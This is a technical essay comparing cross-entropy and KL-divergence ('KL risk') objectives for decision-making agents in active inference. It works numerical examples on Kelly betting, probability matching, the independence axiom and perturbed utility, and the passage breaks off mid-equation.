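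With p* = (0.75, 0.25), the cross-entropy is 0.29 nats for apples alone and 0.56 for the split, which is consistent with Bird Concept's position. Sennesh replied that someone who wants no oranges should not be willing to pay for one. But a person who always takes the apple when both are on offer can still be willing to pay for an orange when there are no apples.

Sennesh also argued that someone who values two goods equally, and can set the odds in a lottery between them, will choose 50/50. But someone who is indifferent between the goods has no reason to prefer those odds to any others, and under cross-entropy all odds score 0.69 nats. Sennesh's reading fits KL divergence, which is lowest at 50/50 here and at 75/25 in the first case. Sennesh was describing free energy, which contains an entropy term, so the two commenters were partly talking about different objectives.

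### Reversing the order

Elsewhere in the same thread, Paul Christiano stated that maximising expected utility is equivalent to maximising expected log-probability. The commenter vV_Vv replied that the two aren't exactly the same and gave a counterexample.

There are two states of the world. State 0 has utility 0.001 and state 1 has utility 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B leads to it with probability 0.5, so A has the higher expected utility. With β = 1, the preference distribution is (0.50025, 0.49975), which is almost a fair coin. vV_Vv calculated H(p*, q), the average log-loss of the prediction when outcomes come from the preference distribution:

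| Action | Expected utility | H(p*, q) | H(q, p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00099 | 2.31 | 0.6927 |
| B | 0.00050 | 0.69 | 0.6931 |

H(p*, q) favours B by a wide margin because it uses the preference distribution as data and the action's results as a model of that data, and B is a nearly perfect model of a fair coin. A gives only 1 per cent probability to a state that has nearly half the probability under p*, so it has a loss of 4.6 nats about half the time. With the arguments in the right order, H(q, p*), A scores better by only 0.0005 nats, which is exactly the difference in expected utility.

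vV_Vv knew that swapping the arguments would favour A, but objected that this isn't how people normally do inference. That is true. In inference the adjustable distribution is the model, which belongs inside the logarithm. An agent adjusts the frequencies of outcomes, which belong outside it. Christiano conceded that the original formulation favoured actions that generate a lot of entropy, and suggested a repair. The concession was unnecessary, because the expected log-probability of an action's outcomes is −H(q, p*), which contains no reward for entropy.

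The action that minimises H(p*, q) also depends on the scale of the utilities. With β = 2,000, p* becomes (0.88, 0.12), and A now has a lower cross-entropy than B (0.56 against 0.69). Maximising expected utility or minimising H(q, p*) selects A for every positive β.

The order of the arguments matters for KL divergence too. Machine-learning researchers usually call KL(p*‖q), with the target first, the forward divergence, and KL(q‖p*), which is KL risk, the reverse divergence. The forward divergence equals H(p*, q) minus the entropy of p*. No action can change that entropy, so the forward divergence ranks actions exactly as H(p*, q) does.

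Both divergences are zero when q matches p*, but they can rank actions differently when no action produces a match. For example, suppose a cyclist is heading for a tree. Passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, and hitting the tree is much worse, so p* gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The cyclist can steer left, which leads to passing on the left with probability 0.98 and to each of the other outcomes with probability 0.01, or ride with closed eyes, which makes all three outcomes equally likely.

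| Score (lower is better) | Steer left | Close eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, H(q, p*) | 0.75 | 1.78 |
| Reverse divergence, KL(q‖p*) | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Forward divergence, KL(p*‖q) | 1.58 | 0.32 |

The forward divergence favours closing one's eyes, despite the one-in-three chance of a crash, because steering left almost rules out passing on the right. A model of where cyclists go should cover both sides of the tree, but a cyclist only needs to pass on one. The reverse divergence favours steering, but by much less than cross-entropy does, because it also rewards the spread of outcomes from closing one's eyes.

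Loose wording makes the two orders easy to confuse. The LessWrong post *Idealized agents are approximate causal mirrors* describes a utility function as a "target probability distribution". A commenter pointed out that this phrase sounds like an instruction to make the real distribution resemble the target, whereas maximising expected utility puts as much probability as possible on the target's peak. The same commenter first thought that an agent maximising the expected logarithm of its payoff would match the target, then withdrew the claim. Such an agent also wants the best outcome to be certain, and it matches probabilities only when dividing money among bets.

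### Kelly betting

The mathematics of those bets comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over an unreliable private wire, in time to bet on them at the original odds. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected capital, but the wire will eventually be wrong, and the gambler will then lose everything.

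Kelly looked instead for the bet that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. Let b(o) be the fraction of capital staked on outcome o, and let α(o) be the amount the bookmaker returns for each unit staked if o occurs. The gambler's capital is then multiplied by b(o)α(o). Over many bets, the multipliers compound, so their logarithms add up, and by the law of large numbers the growth per bet approaches the expected logarithm:

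G = Σ q(o) ln [b(o)α(o)] = Σ q(o) ln α(o) − H(q, b)

The gambler cannot change the first term, so the lowest cross-entropy gives the fastest growth. Like a forecaster, the gambler controls the second argument, and the best choice is b = q, which means the stakes match the probabilities. Kelly remarks that the gambler "ignores the posted odds".

If a bookmaker in the town offers even money on dry and wet days, the best split is 70 per cent of the capital on dry and 30 per cent on wet. This is equivalent to betting 40 per cent on dry and keeping the other 60 per cent, since the 30 per cent staked on wet cancels out an equal stake on dry.

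| Share staked on dry | Expected multiplier per day | Growth rate, nats per day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.16 | 0.082 |
| 90% | 1.32 | −0.071 |
| 100% | 1.40 | −∞ |

After 100 days, of which 70 are dry, the first gambler has about 3,700 times the original capital. The second has less than a thousandth of it, despite a higher expected multiplier each day. The second gambler's expected capital is high because of rare runs with many more dry days.

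The two growth rates differ by 0.15 nats, the same as the overconfident forecaster's excess log-loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this equality to put a monetary value on forecasting errors. The bookmaker's odds also imply a forecast, here 50 per cent. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the log of a Kelly bettor's realised multiplier equals the bettor's log score minus the bookmaker's. A gambler therefore makes money in the long run only if their forecasts are better than those implied by the odds.

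These results assume that the bookmaker takes no cut. With a cut, bets that cancel each other out lose money, so the gambler has to hold some cash and pay attention to the odds. Kelly compared the strategy only with others that divide capital in the same proportions every time.

Matching stakes to probabilities is right because each stake is inside a logarithm, so moving money from wet to dry brings diminishing gains on dry days and growing losses on wet ones. The probabilities are outside the logarithm, so changing them does not bring diminishing returns. A gambler who staked 70 per cent on dry and could also control the weather would make every day dry, because capital grows by 40 per cent on a dry day and shrinks by 40 per cent on a wet one.

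Even for stakes, matching the probabilities makes sense only if winnings are reinvested. Kelly considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings add up instead of compounding, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. At the town's odds, betting it all on a dry day returns an average of 1.40 dollars, while dividing it 70/30 returns 1.16. With probability one, a gambler who bets the whole dollar this way eventually gets ahead of one who divides it.

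### Fitting models for an investor

Kelly's formula gives a reason to fit models by log-loss even if nobody values accuracy for its own sake. Friedman and Sandow (2003), in *Learning Probabilistic Models*, judge a model by how well an investor would do by betting on it. The investor chooses bets that maximise expected utility of wealth under the model, but the true probabilities determine the results. If the bets are on the weather, the investor cares about rain only because it affects their wealth, whereas a cross-entropy planner assigns utility to the weather itself.

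The method balances consistency with the training data against closeness to a benchmark model chosen in advance. Each balance between the two gives one candidate model, which maximises the investor's worst-case advantage over the benchmark. The method then selects the candidate with the highest expected utility on new data.

Friedman and Sandow measure closeness with a generalised KL divergence, which *A Utility-Based Approach to Some Information Measures* (Friedman, Huang and Sandow, 2007) defines as the expected utility an investor loses by betting on a wrong model instead of the true probabilities. For logarithmic utility, this loss is the KL divergence. Friedman and Sandow show that their method reduces to the standard one based on KL divergence if and only if the investor's utility function belongs to a three-parameter logarithmic family.

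Investors whose utility is not logarithmic should not match probabilities, and their loss from a wrong forecast depends on the odds. Suppose an investor who starts with one unit of capital has utility −1/W for final wealth W, which implies more caution than the logarithm. At even money, the best split in the town is 60 per cent on dry and 40 per cent on wet. If the investor believes the forecast of 90 per cent, the split becomes 75/25 and expected utility falls by 0.108. If the bookmaker instead returns 1.25 for each unit staked on dry and 5 for each unit on wet, the same mistaken forecast reduces expected utility by 0.087. With logarithmic utility, the loss is 0.15 nats at either set of odds, so two models can be compared for an investor with that utility without knowing what bets will be available.

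## KL risk: matching the preference distribution instead of reaching its peak

KL risk is cross-entropy with the entropy of the prediction subtracted:

KL(q‖p*) = H(q, p*) − H(q)

An action can therefore lower its KL risk either by making good outcomes more likely or by making the outcome harder to predict.

Because of the entropy term, the two scores give different rankings of A for certain and the lottery that gives A, B or C with the probabilities in p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A for certain has zero entropy, so nothing is subtracted from its cross-entropy, while the lottery's entropy equals its cross-entropy and brings its KL risk to zero.

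| Action | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| A, B or C with the probabilities in p* | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0 |

A cross-entropy planner takes A, while a risk-minimising planner takes the lottery, even though the lottery yields the worst outcome one time in ten. The lottery's KL divergence from the preference distribution is zero, and no action can have a lower one.

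Matching is reasonable if p* describes the proportions that someone wants over many occasions. For example, a radio station may want 60 per cent of its songs to be jazz, 30 per cent blues and 10 per cent folk. But someone who chooses only once gets a single outcome, with no later ones to make up the proportions. Even the station doesn't need KL risk, because it can use a preference distribution over whole sequences, like the diner who wanted fish once and pasta once. A cross-entropy planner would then schedule the right mix instead of leaving it to chance.

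Descriptions of KL risk tend to obscure the difference between matching the preference distribution and reaching its peak. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), minimising KL risk drives the agent towards states that conform to its preferences, which sounds like reaching the best ones. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* treats low risk as equivalent to high "extrinsic value", the active-inference term for how well a plan serves the agent's goals. But *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that the literature usually reserves that term for the cross-entropy part of the score. Risk and cross-entropy are equivalent only where entropy doesn't change how plans are ranked.

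### Why the scale of utility matters

Suppose the preference distribution comes from a utility function, so that p* is proportional to exp(βu). Substituting this into KL risk gives

KL(q‖p*) = −β EU(q) − H(q) + ln Z

Since Z is the same for every action, minimising KL risk means maximising

EU(q) + H(q)/β

In KL risk, β sets the trade-off between utility and entropy, so one more nat of entropy lowers the risk as much as 1/β more units of expected utility. In cross-entropy, β multiplies everything that varies between actions, so it cannot change their ranking. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for rewards summed over time.

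If u = ln p* for the original preferences, multiplying u by β leaves the two actions the same but makes p* more sharply peaked.

| β | p*(A), p*(B), p*(C) | Cross-entropy: A, lottery | KL risk: A, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.511, 0.898 | 0.511, 0 |
| 2 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.245, 1.019 | 0.245, 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.885, 0.111, 0.004 | 0.122, 1.283 | 0.122, 0.385 |

A has the lower cross-entropy in every row. The lottery has the lower KL risk at β = 1 and β = 2, and A has the lower KL risk at β = 3. The lottery's expected utility is 0.387 lower than A's and its entropy is 0.898 higher, so their KL risks are equal at β = 0.898/0.387, or about 2.32.

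The guest choosing between train, car and bus to get to a wedding faces the same problem. The train has a higher expected utility than the car (1.4 against 1.3), but the car's outcome is less predictable, with an entropy of 1.03 nats against the train's 0.61. At β = 1, the car has a KL risk of 0.08 and the train 0.40. The train has the lower risk only when β exceeds 4.2.

The guest's preferences between lotteries don't determine which of these values of β is right. A cross-entropy planner acts correctly with any of them, but a risk-minimising planner needs the right one. Whoever writes down p* sets β, whether or not they realise it.

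*Prior preferences in active inference agents* argues that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how this distribution is chosen, and tests some alternatives on agents crossing a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on a single square, while "soft" ones spread it according to distance from the goal. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts each. When the agents also had a separate target for each step, every agent with hard preferences reached the corner from the eighth attempt onwards, but some with soft preferences still failed occasionally. Without the intermediate targets, soft preferences did marginally better. The sharpness of the preferences therefore affects behaviour, but the experiment does not isolate KL risk as the reason, because these agents also sought information about where each move would take them.

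### Evidence objectives and divergence objectives

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) classifies objectives by this contrast. With an evidence objective, the agent maximises Σ q(o|a) ln p*(o), the negative cross-entropy. With a divergence objective, it minimises KL(q‖p*). The paper places reward maximisation and most of reinforcement learning in the first class and KL control in the second.

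A simulation compared the two objectives for an agent with almost complete control. The preference distribution was the sum of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4 with variances of 1 and 0.4. The predicted distribution also had two bell curves, which an optimiser could move and reshape freely. The prediction collapsed into an extremely narrow spike at the peak of the preference distribution under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost exactly under the divergence objective.

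If the two curves have equal weight, the peak lies near 4, because the narrower curve is taller. Half the preferred probability lies around 1, but an agent following the evidence objective ignores it. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), which repeats the simulation, describes the divergence objective as making moderately preferred observations occur in proportion to how much the agent prefers them.

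For continuous outcomes like these, the KL risk penalty for precision has no upper limit. Suppose an archer's preference distribution for the sideways error of an arrow is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the archer's actual errors have the same distribution, the KL risk is zero. If practice reduces their standard deviation to 1 centimetre, the KL risk rises to 1.81 nats, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 nats. Cross-entropy falls by about half a nat with the first reduction and slightly more with later ones. Cross-entropy is therefore the right choice if the bell curve is meant to express a preference for landing as close to the centre as possible.

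A cross-entropy planner narrows its possible futures only when that makes better outcomes more likely. Millidge and colleagues also write the evidence objective, correctly, as −KL(q‖p*) − H(q), and conclude that it favors keeping possible futures as narrow as possible. But the KL term can offset the entropy term. Under the original p*, getting B for certain has a cross-entropy of 1.204, and so does a gamble that gives A with probability 0.613 and C otherwise. The gamble has much more entropy, but its KL divergence is lower by the same amount, so the planner is indifferent between the two. KL risk does reward entropy itself, so it is lower for the gamble (0.54) than for B (1.20).

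A footnote in the same paper justifies the logarithm as numerically convenient and otherwise harmless, since it preserves order. That is true for single outcomes, but the logarithm can change the order of averages, as the choice between B and an even gamble on A or C showed.

### Does KL risk explain probability matching?

When making repeated choices, many people choose each option about as often as it pays off, a habit psychologists call "probability matching". Suppose one button pays off on 70 per cent of trials and another on the remaining 30 per cent. Always pressing the first button wins 70 per cent of the time, while pressing it on a random 70 per cent of trials and the other button on the rest wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time.

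Millidge and colleagues suggest that people who match their choices to the odds are minimising a divergence. In their example, one option is rewarded 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and people choose the worse option on about a tenth of trials. They state that a divergence objective produces precisely this behaviour. They argue that it earns slightly less reward in a simple task, but that the extra exploration could make up for the loss in a changing world.

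The claim confuses two kinds of matching. KL risk over winning and losing makes the frequency of wins match p*(win). Probability matching makes the frequency of choices match the success rates of the options. These coincide only by accident. If someone picks the better option with probability x, they win with probability

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

KL risk is lowest when this equals p*(win), or comes as close to it as the options allow.

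| p*(win) | Share of choices that minimises KL risk: better option, worse option |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50%, 50% |
| 0.66 | 70%, 30% |
| 0.82 | 90%, 10% |
| 0.90 or more | 100%, 0% |

The 90/10 pattern appears only at p*(win) = 0.82. A person with p*(win) = 0.9 always chooses the better option, as a utility maximiser would. Matching in the 70/30 task requires p*(win) = 0.58, so a person who matched in both tasks would have to care less about winning in the 70/30 task. With p*(win) fixed at 0.82, the person would match in the 90/10 task but always choose the better option in the 70/30 task.

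The result also assumes that people choose a probability of pressing each button. If they instead evaluate the two buttons separately on each trial and press the one with the lower KL risk, then with p*(win) = 0.82 they press the better button every time, because the better button's risk is 0.03 nats and the other's is 1.24.

One could instead define the preference distribution over the buttons themselves and set it to 90/10. KL risk would then produce the pattern, but only because p* already specified it.

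Experiments give the account mixed support at best. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022), people made 240 predictions about which of several shapes would earn money. In some versions, one shape was right 70 per cent of the time. People chose it on about 70 per cent of trials in the first quarter of the experiment, but significantly more often by the midway point. The increase was greater with three shapes, where the other two were each right 15 per cent of the time. Guinea baboons doing matched tasks for food tended to choose the best shape almost every time, at least under the standard reward procedure.

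KL risk can explain some of the difference between two and three shapes. A person with p*(win) = 0.58 should choose the best shape 70 per cent of the time when there are two and 78 per cent when there are three. The effect of practice is harder to explain. Somebody who first thinks the better of two shapes is right only 55 per cent of the time cannot expect to reach a win rate of 0.58, so they should choose that shape every time. As their estimate rises towards the true 70 per cent, they should choose it less, but people chose it more.

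Other explanations fit the trend better. People may be searching for a pattern in a random sequence and give up as the search becomes harder or less promising. Saldana and colleagues report that people who match do better than others when there is a pattern to find, and that people match less after learning that the sequence is random. Pattern search can't fully explain matching, because some people still match when they see only totals. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* points to two other habits, trying out options to learn about them and giving extra weight to the latest results, neither of which requires anyone to want to lose some of the time.

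### Details that nobody cares about

The prediction for the 90/10 task changes again if each observation includes the button pressed as well as whether the person won. If p* treats the buttons as equally good, switching between them now adds entropy, and KL risk yields 90/10 choosing at p*(win) = 0.94 instead of 0.82. The difference comes only from recording another variable, since the person's attitudes to winning and to the buttons are the same in both versions.

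The problem is simplest when the preference distribution is uniform. If a diner likes four flavours of ice cream equally, every way of ordering has a cross-entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. KL risk, however, is 1.39 nats for ordering vanilla and zero for drawing a flavour uniformly at random. A diner who minimises KL risk would therefore prefer not to know which flavour will come, despite liking them all equally.

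That is harmless if only flavour matters, because the diner loses nothing by ordering at random. It does harm when something important has to be weighed against the irrelevant detail. Suppose a rail passenger's preference distribution p* gives probability 0.8 to arriving on time and 0.2 to arriving late. Each train has 100 seats, and the passenger doesn't care which seat they get, so p* divides each probability equally among the seats. One train arrives on time and assigns the passenger seat 12, while another arrives late and assigns a seat at random.

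| Train | Cross-entropy | KL risk |
|---|---|---|
| On time, seat 12 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Late, random seat | 6.21 | 1.61 |
| On time, random seat | 4.83 | 0.22 |

A passenger who minimises KL risk prefers the late train with random seating to the punctual train with a fixed seat. Including the seat number adds ln 100 = 4.61 nats to every train's cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy ranking doesn't change. Random seating also adds 4.61 nats of entropy to the trains that use it, and KL risk subtracts this entropy from the cross-entropy. Without seat numbers, cross-entropy and KL risk would both be 0.22 nats for arriving on time and 1.61 nats for arriving late.

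A little irrelevant detail is enough to cause the reversal. The passenger's odds in favour of punctuality are 4 to 1, so the reversal happens with any train that has more than four seats. With 100 seats, the odds would have to exceed 100 to 1 for the punctual train to have the lower KL risk.

If every train allocated seats in the same way, seat numbers would add the same entropy to each train and wouldn't affect the choice between them. A designer can also leave seat numbers out of the list of observations. This gets difficult with observations such as camera images, where most of the variation between images is irrelevant and the agent's actions affect how much of it there is.

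### Fixing the entropy by adding variables

Adding variables can also remove the disagreement, and Wentworth uses this to interpret expected-utility maximisation as making the world resemble a model. If no action can change the entropy, an agent that minimises cross-entropy is trying to make q as similar to p* as possible.

When actions do change the entropy, Wentworth enlarges the description of the world until they don't. Suppose an agent can determine some quantity either by flipping a coin or by rolling a die, which has more entropy. The enlarged description includes the results of both the flip and the roll, which happen whatever the agent does. The agent decides only which result sets the quantity it cares about, so the total entropy is that of one flip and one roll either way. The enlarged preference distribution is uniform over the added results, so it expresses no preference among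 them.

The same step reverses the verdict on A, B and C. Let a random draw with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 take place whatever the agent chooses. If the agent takes A, it ignores the draw. If it takes the lottery, the draw determines the outcome. An observation now consists of the outcome and the result of the draw, and p* spreads each outcome's probability equally over the three possible draws. The total entropy is 0.898 for both actions, and the KL risks are

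A for certain: 0.511 + ln 3 − 0.898 = 0.712

Lottery: 0.898 + ln 3 − 0.898 = 1.099

A's KL risk is now 0.387 nats lower than the lottery's, which is exactly its advantage in cross-entropy. The available actions, the probabilities of their outcomes and the agent's preferences over those outcomes are all unchanged. A risk-minimising planner's choice between A and the lottery therefore depends on whether the description includes a draw that no one values.

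In a comment on the post, Edouard Harris worked out a general version, which Wentworth confirmed. It adds a variable that is independent of the original outcome and gives it a uniform preference distribution. Independent entropies add up, so the new variable must be most random for the actions whose original outcomes are most predictable. It works like the passenger's seat number, except that here its randomness exactly cancels the differences in entropy instead of creating them. If it has m possible values, KL risk over the enlarged description is

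H(q, p*) + ln m − H(total)

where H(q, p*) is the cross-entropy for the original outcome. The last two terms are the same for every action.

The construction proves the result Wentworth wants, that any expected-utility problem on a finite set of outcomes has a description in which KL risk gives the same answers. It does not justify using KL risk with an arbitrary description. Choosing the padding requires already knowing the entropy of each action, and then it is easier to drop the entropy term and minimise cross-entropy.

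Wentworth also mentions thermodynamics as a setting where an agent cannot reduce entropy. Leon Lang's review of the post goes too far in saying that physics prevents us from influencing entropy. The second law prevents the total entropy of an isolated system from falling, but different actions can still raise it by different amounts. The entropy of a complete microscopic description would stay constant under reversible laws, but no one specifies preferences in that much detail.

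### When the objectives agree

KL risk reverses the cross-entropy ranking of two actions exactly when the action with the higher cross-entropy also has the higher entropy, and their entropies differ by more than their cross-entropies do. With n possible outcomes, entropies can differ by at most ln n nats. The two rankings therefore always agree when the cross-entropies differ by more than ln n nats (about 1.10 for three outcomes). When the difference is smaller, whether they agree depends on the actions.

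The two objectives rank actions identically when the actions' predicted distributions have equal entropy. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which predictions and preferences are both bell-shaped, and actions can move the prediction but not change its width. As β grows, the preference distribution narrows to a spike at the most rewarding state, and the best action centres the prediction on that state. A cross-entropy planner would choose the same action as a KL-risk planner at every β, because the prediction has the same entropy under every action.

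Cross-entropy and KL risk also agree when each action has a certain outcome, since all the entropies are then zero. An anonymous commenter on Wentworth's post objected that an agent with full control would simply make the best outcome certain, which made the decomposition "all about the entropy term". Wentworth replied that the KL term determines which outcome the agent makes certain. Both points are correct for cross-entropy. An agent scored only on KL risk will choose the best outcome only if it has to pick one of the certain outcomes. If it can randomize, it will mix the outcomes until their probabilities match p*.

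For this reason, it matters which entropy a planner subtracts. Nuijten and colleagues' version of risk-minimising planning subtracts the entropy of the next state given the current state and the action. This does not reward choosing actions at random, so their method reduces to cross-entropy planning when the environment is deterministic and the agent knows how it works. In the nine-square grid, moves were deterministic, but the agents had to learn their results, and their predictions had some entropy until they did.

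Millidge and colleagues say that the two objectives become identical when the preference distribution is highly peaked. Their scores still differ by H(q), but differences in expected utility outweigh it as the peak sharpens. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β goes to infinity, the action sequences that minimise KL risk all maximise expected reward. For a finite set of options, some finite β is enough for this. In the choice between A and the lottery, that β is 2.32, which gives A a probability of about 0.82 under p*.

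How sharp p* must be depends on the options, so no single β works for every decision. At β = 10, a planner that minimises KL risk gives up as much as a tenth of a unit of expected utility for each extra nat of entropy, so it chooses the worse of two options if that option has one more nat of entropy and the utility gap is smaller than a tenth. Putting all of p*'s probability on the best outcome doesn't solve the problem, because any chance of failure, small or large, then makes the KL risk infinite. The theorem is instead about the choices made at each finite β as β grows.

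Even in the limit, minimizing KL risk uses entropy to break ties, selecting the sequence whose future states are most spread out among those with equal expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as leaving options open, but that description fits only if the spread comes from choices the agent can still make. For example, a traveller who boards a random train that doesn't stop before the terminus has a very uncertain destination but no choice about where to get off.

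## KL risk, the axioms of expected utility and attitudes to gambles

A parent has one concert ticket and two children, and would be equally happy for either child to go. The preference distribution over who gets the ticket is therefore p* = (0.5, 0.5). The parent can choose a child or toss a fair coin.

| Action | Cross-entropy | KL risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to the elder child | 0.69 | 0.69 |
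| Give it to the younger child | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.69 | 0 |

A cross-entropy planner is indifferent between all three actions, while a risk-minimising planner is indifferent between the children but strictly prefers to toss the coin. If the coin favours the elder child, handing over the ticket then has a KL risk of 0.69 and another toss has a KL risk of zero, so the risk-minimising planner would like to toss again.

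### Why only cross-entropy satisfies independence

The independence axiom says that an agent's choice between two lotteries should not change when a coin toss might replace both of them with the same third lottery. Cross-entropy satisfies the axiom because it is linear in the predicted probabilities. For any lotteries L and N,

H(aL + (1 − a)N, p*) = aH(L, p*) + (1 − a)H(N, p*)

Replacing L with M changes only the first term on the right, so L scores better than M inside the mixture exactly when it scores better alone.

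KL divergence has an extra term. If R is the mixture aL + (1 − a)N, then

KL(R‖p*) = a KL(L‖p*) + (1 − a) KL(N‖p*) − J

where J = a KL(L‖R) + (1 − a) KL(N‖R)

By Gibbs' inequality, J is positive whenever L and N differ and a is strictly between 0 and 1. A mixture therefore has a lower KL risk than the average of its parts, which is what strict convexity of KL divergence means. J is also the mutual information between the coin and the outcome, or how much seeing the outcome tells someone about the toss. Seeing which child gets the ticket reveals the parent's toss completely, so J is ln 2.

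Because J depends on which lottery goes into the mixture, it can reverse a strict preference. With p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a certain A has a KL risk of 0.51 and a certain B has a KL risk of 1.20, so the agent prefers A. Now suppose the agent chooses A or B before a fair coin toss, and gets its choice on heads but A on tails. Choosing A still has a KL risk of 0.51, but choosing B produces an even gamble between A and B, which has a KL risk of only 0.16, so the agent chooses B.

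The reversal can occur only if the two branches of the coin toss share outcomes. If N shares no outcomes with L or M, the outcome always shows how the coin landed, so J equals the coin's entropy in both mixtures and KL risk ranks them as independence requires. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* introduces the axiom with a case of this kind. A coin toss decides whether a trip is to Freedonia or Sylvania, and someone offers extra travel money if it is to Freedonia. A planner that minimises KL risk and likes money accepts the offer, because the two possible outcomes still differ when the money is added.

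The same planner can refuse a larger improvement. Suppose p* gives Freedonia 0.6 and Sylvania 0.4, and the planner is offered the preferred trip to Freedonia in place of the trip to Sylvania. Accepting makes Freedonia certain but raises the KL risk from 0.02 to 0.51.

### Tossing the coin again

The parent's wish for a second toss illustrates a general difficulty for agents that break independence, which decision theorists discuss in terms of consequentialism and dynamic consistency. An agent satisfies consequentialism if it considers only what can still happen, not what might have happened, and dynamic consistency if it makes the choices it planned to make. A parent who recalculates KL risk after the toss satisfies consequentialism but violates dynamic consistency by abandoning the plan to give the ticket to whoever won.

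Abandoning the plan can make the score worse. Suppose the effort of each toss adds 0.1 nats to the score. Another toss always looks worthwhile, because it removes 0.69 nats of KL risk and adds only 0.1. After seven tosses, the effort has added 0.7 nats, more than the penalty for choosing a child outright, and the parent still has the ticket.

Defenders of such preferences can drop consequentialism and hold that a risk someone has already borne still counts. Both children had their chance, so the parent can hand over the ticket. On this view, a risk-minimising planner scores complete plans once, at the start, and then carries out the chosen plan without rescoring the rest of it.

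### Local utility and dominance

One can reject independence and keep the rest of decision theory. Motivated by experiments in which people systematically break the axiom, Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that the main tools of expected-utility analysis need only a much weaker assumption, that preferences change smoothly as probabilities change. An agent with smooth preferences evaluates small changes to a lottery as an expected-utility maximiser would, using a "local" utility function that can vary from one lottery to another.

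For KL risk, the local utility of an outcome is

u(o; q) = ln p*(o) − ln q(o)

The local utility of an outcome o is ln p*(o) − ln q(o). Moving a small probability ε from one outcome to another reduces KL risk by approximately ε times the gain in local utility. The ln p*(o) term is the ordinary utility from cross-entropy, and the −ln q(o) term makes an outcome less valuable the more probable it already is. When q equals p*, every outcome has a local utility of zero, and no small change reduces KL risk.

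An outcome with zero probability has an infinite local utility, so the smoothness assumption fails there. If p* gives such an outcome some probability, the agent will always accept a small enough chance of it, however bad it is. For example, under p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), replacing A for certain with a 99 per cent chance of A and a 1 per cent chance of C, the worst outcome, reduces KL risk from 0.51 to 0.47. If A and C are the only outcomes available, KL risk is lowest when the chance of C is one in seven.

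This violates first-order stochastic dominance, a principle that most critics of independence want to keep. One lottery dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching each level of quality, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Getting A for certain dominates every lottery that includes C.

In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) build this principle into a theory of people who randomise on purpose. Their agent considers every mixture of the options on a menu and picks the one whose overall distribution of outcomes it likes best. Randomness has no value in itself, but a mixture can be better than any of its parts, as it is for the parent. The theory also assumes that the agent prefers a dominating lottery to the one it dominates. KL risk fits the theory's account of mixtures but not its assumption about dominance.

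Many models of random choice assume "regularity", the condition that removing an option from a menu never makes any remaining option less likely to be chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that, if preferences are continuous, an agent who randomises for any reason other than indifference must violate regularity for at least one menu, because the options in a good mixture complement one another. This result has a counterpart for KL risk.

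Suppose the parent can also put the ticket in a raffle, which gives it to each child with probability 0.45 and to a stranger with probability 0.1. Let p* be 0.495 for each child and 0.01 for the stranger. KL risk is zero if the parent hands the ticket directly to each child 45 per cent of the time and uses the raffle for the remaining 10 per cent. If the younger child is away and can get the ticket only through the raffle, the best mixture uses the raffle about 80 per cent of the time. The parent then hands the ticket directly to the elder child only about 20 per cent of the time, down from 45 per cent, even though the only change is that the parent can no longer hand it directly to the younger child.

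### Perturbed utility and a forecasting opponent

Economists have also studied objectives with almost the same formula as KL risk. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, consider an agent that chooses each item z on a menu with some probability P(z), and sets these probabilities to maximise

Σ [u(z)P(z) − c(P(z))]

The cost c is a convex function, so the agent can do better by spreading probability over several items than by choosing one for certain. The most common cost function, c(P) = ηP ln P, makes each P(z) proportional to exp(u(z)/η), a rule economists call logit choice. If every item is an outcome the agent would get for certain by choosing it, minimising KL risk is the case with u = ln p* and η = 1. The agent then chooses each item with probability proportional to its preferred probability, p*(z).

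The two objectives differ when the items are themselves lotteries, because perturbed utility rewards only randomness in the agent's choice, whereas KL risk also rewards randomness in the world. An agent with perturbed utility would not find a late train more attractive just because its seats are allocated at random.

Fudenberg and colleagues offer two interpretations of c. It may be the cost of taking care, since avoiding errors requires effort. Alternatively, the agent may be unsure of its own utilities and randomise to protect itself against a malevolent Nature that sets them. A version of the second interpretation gives KL risk a clear purpose. By Gibbs' inequality,

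−KL(q‖p*) = min over r of Σ q(o) [ln p*(o) − ln r(o)]

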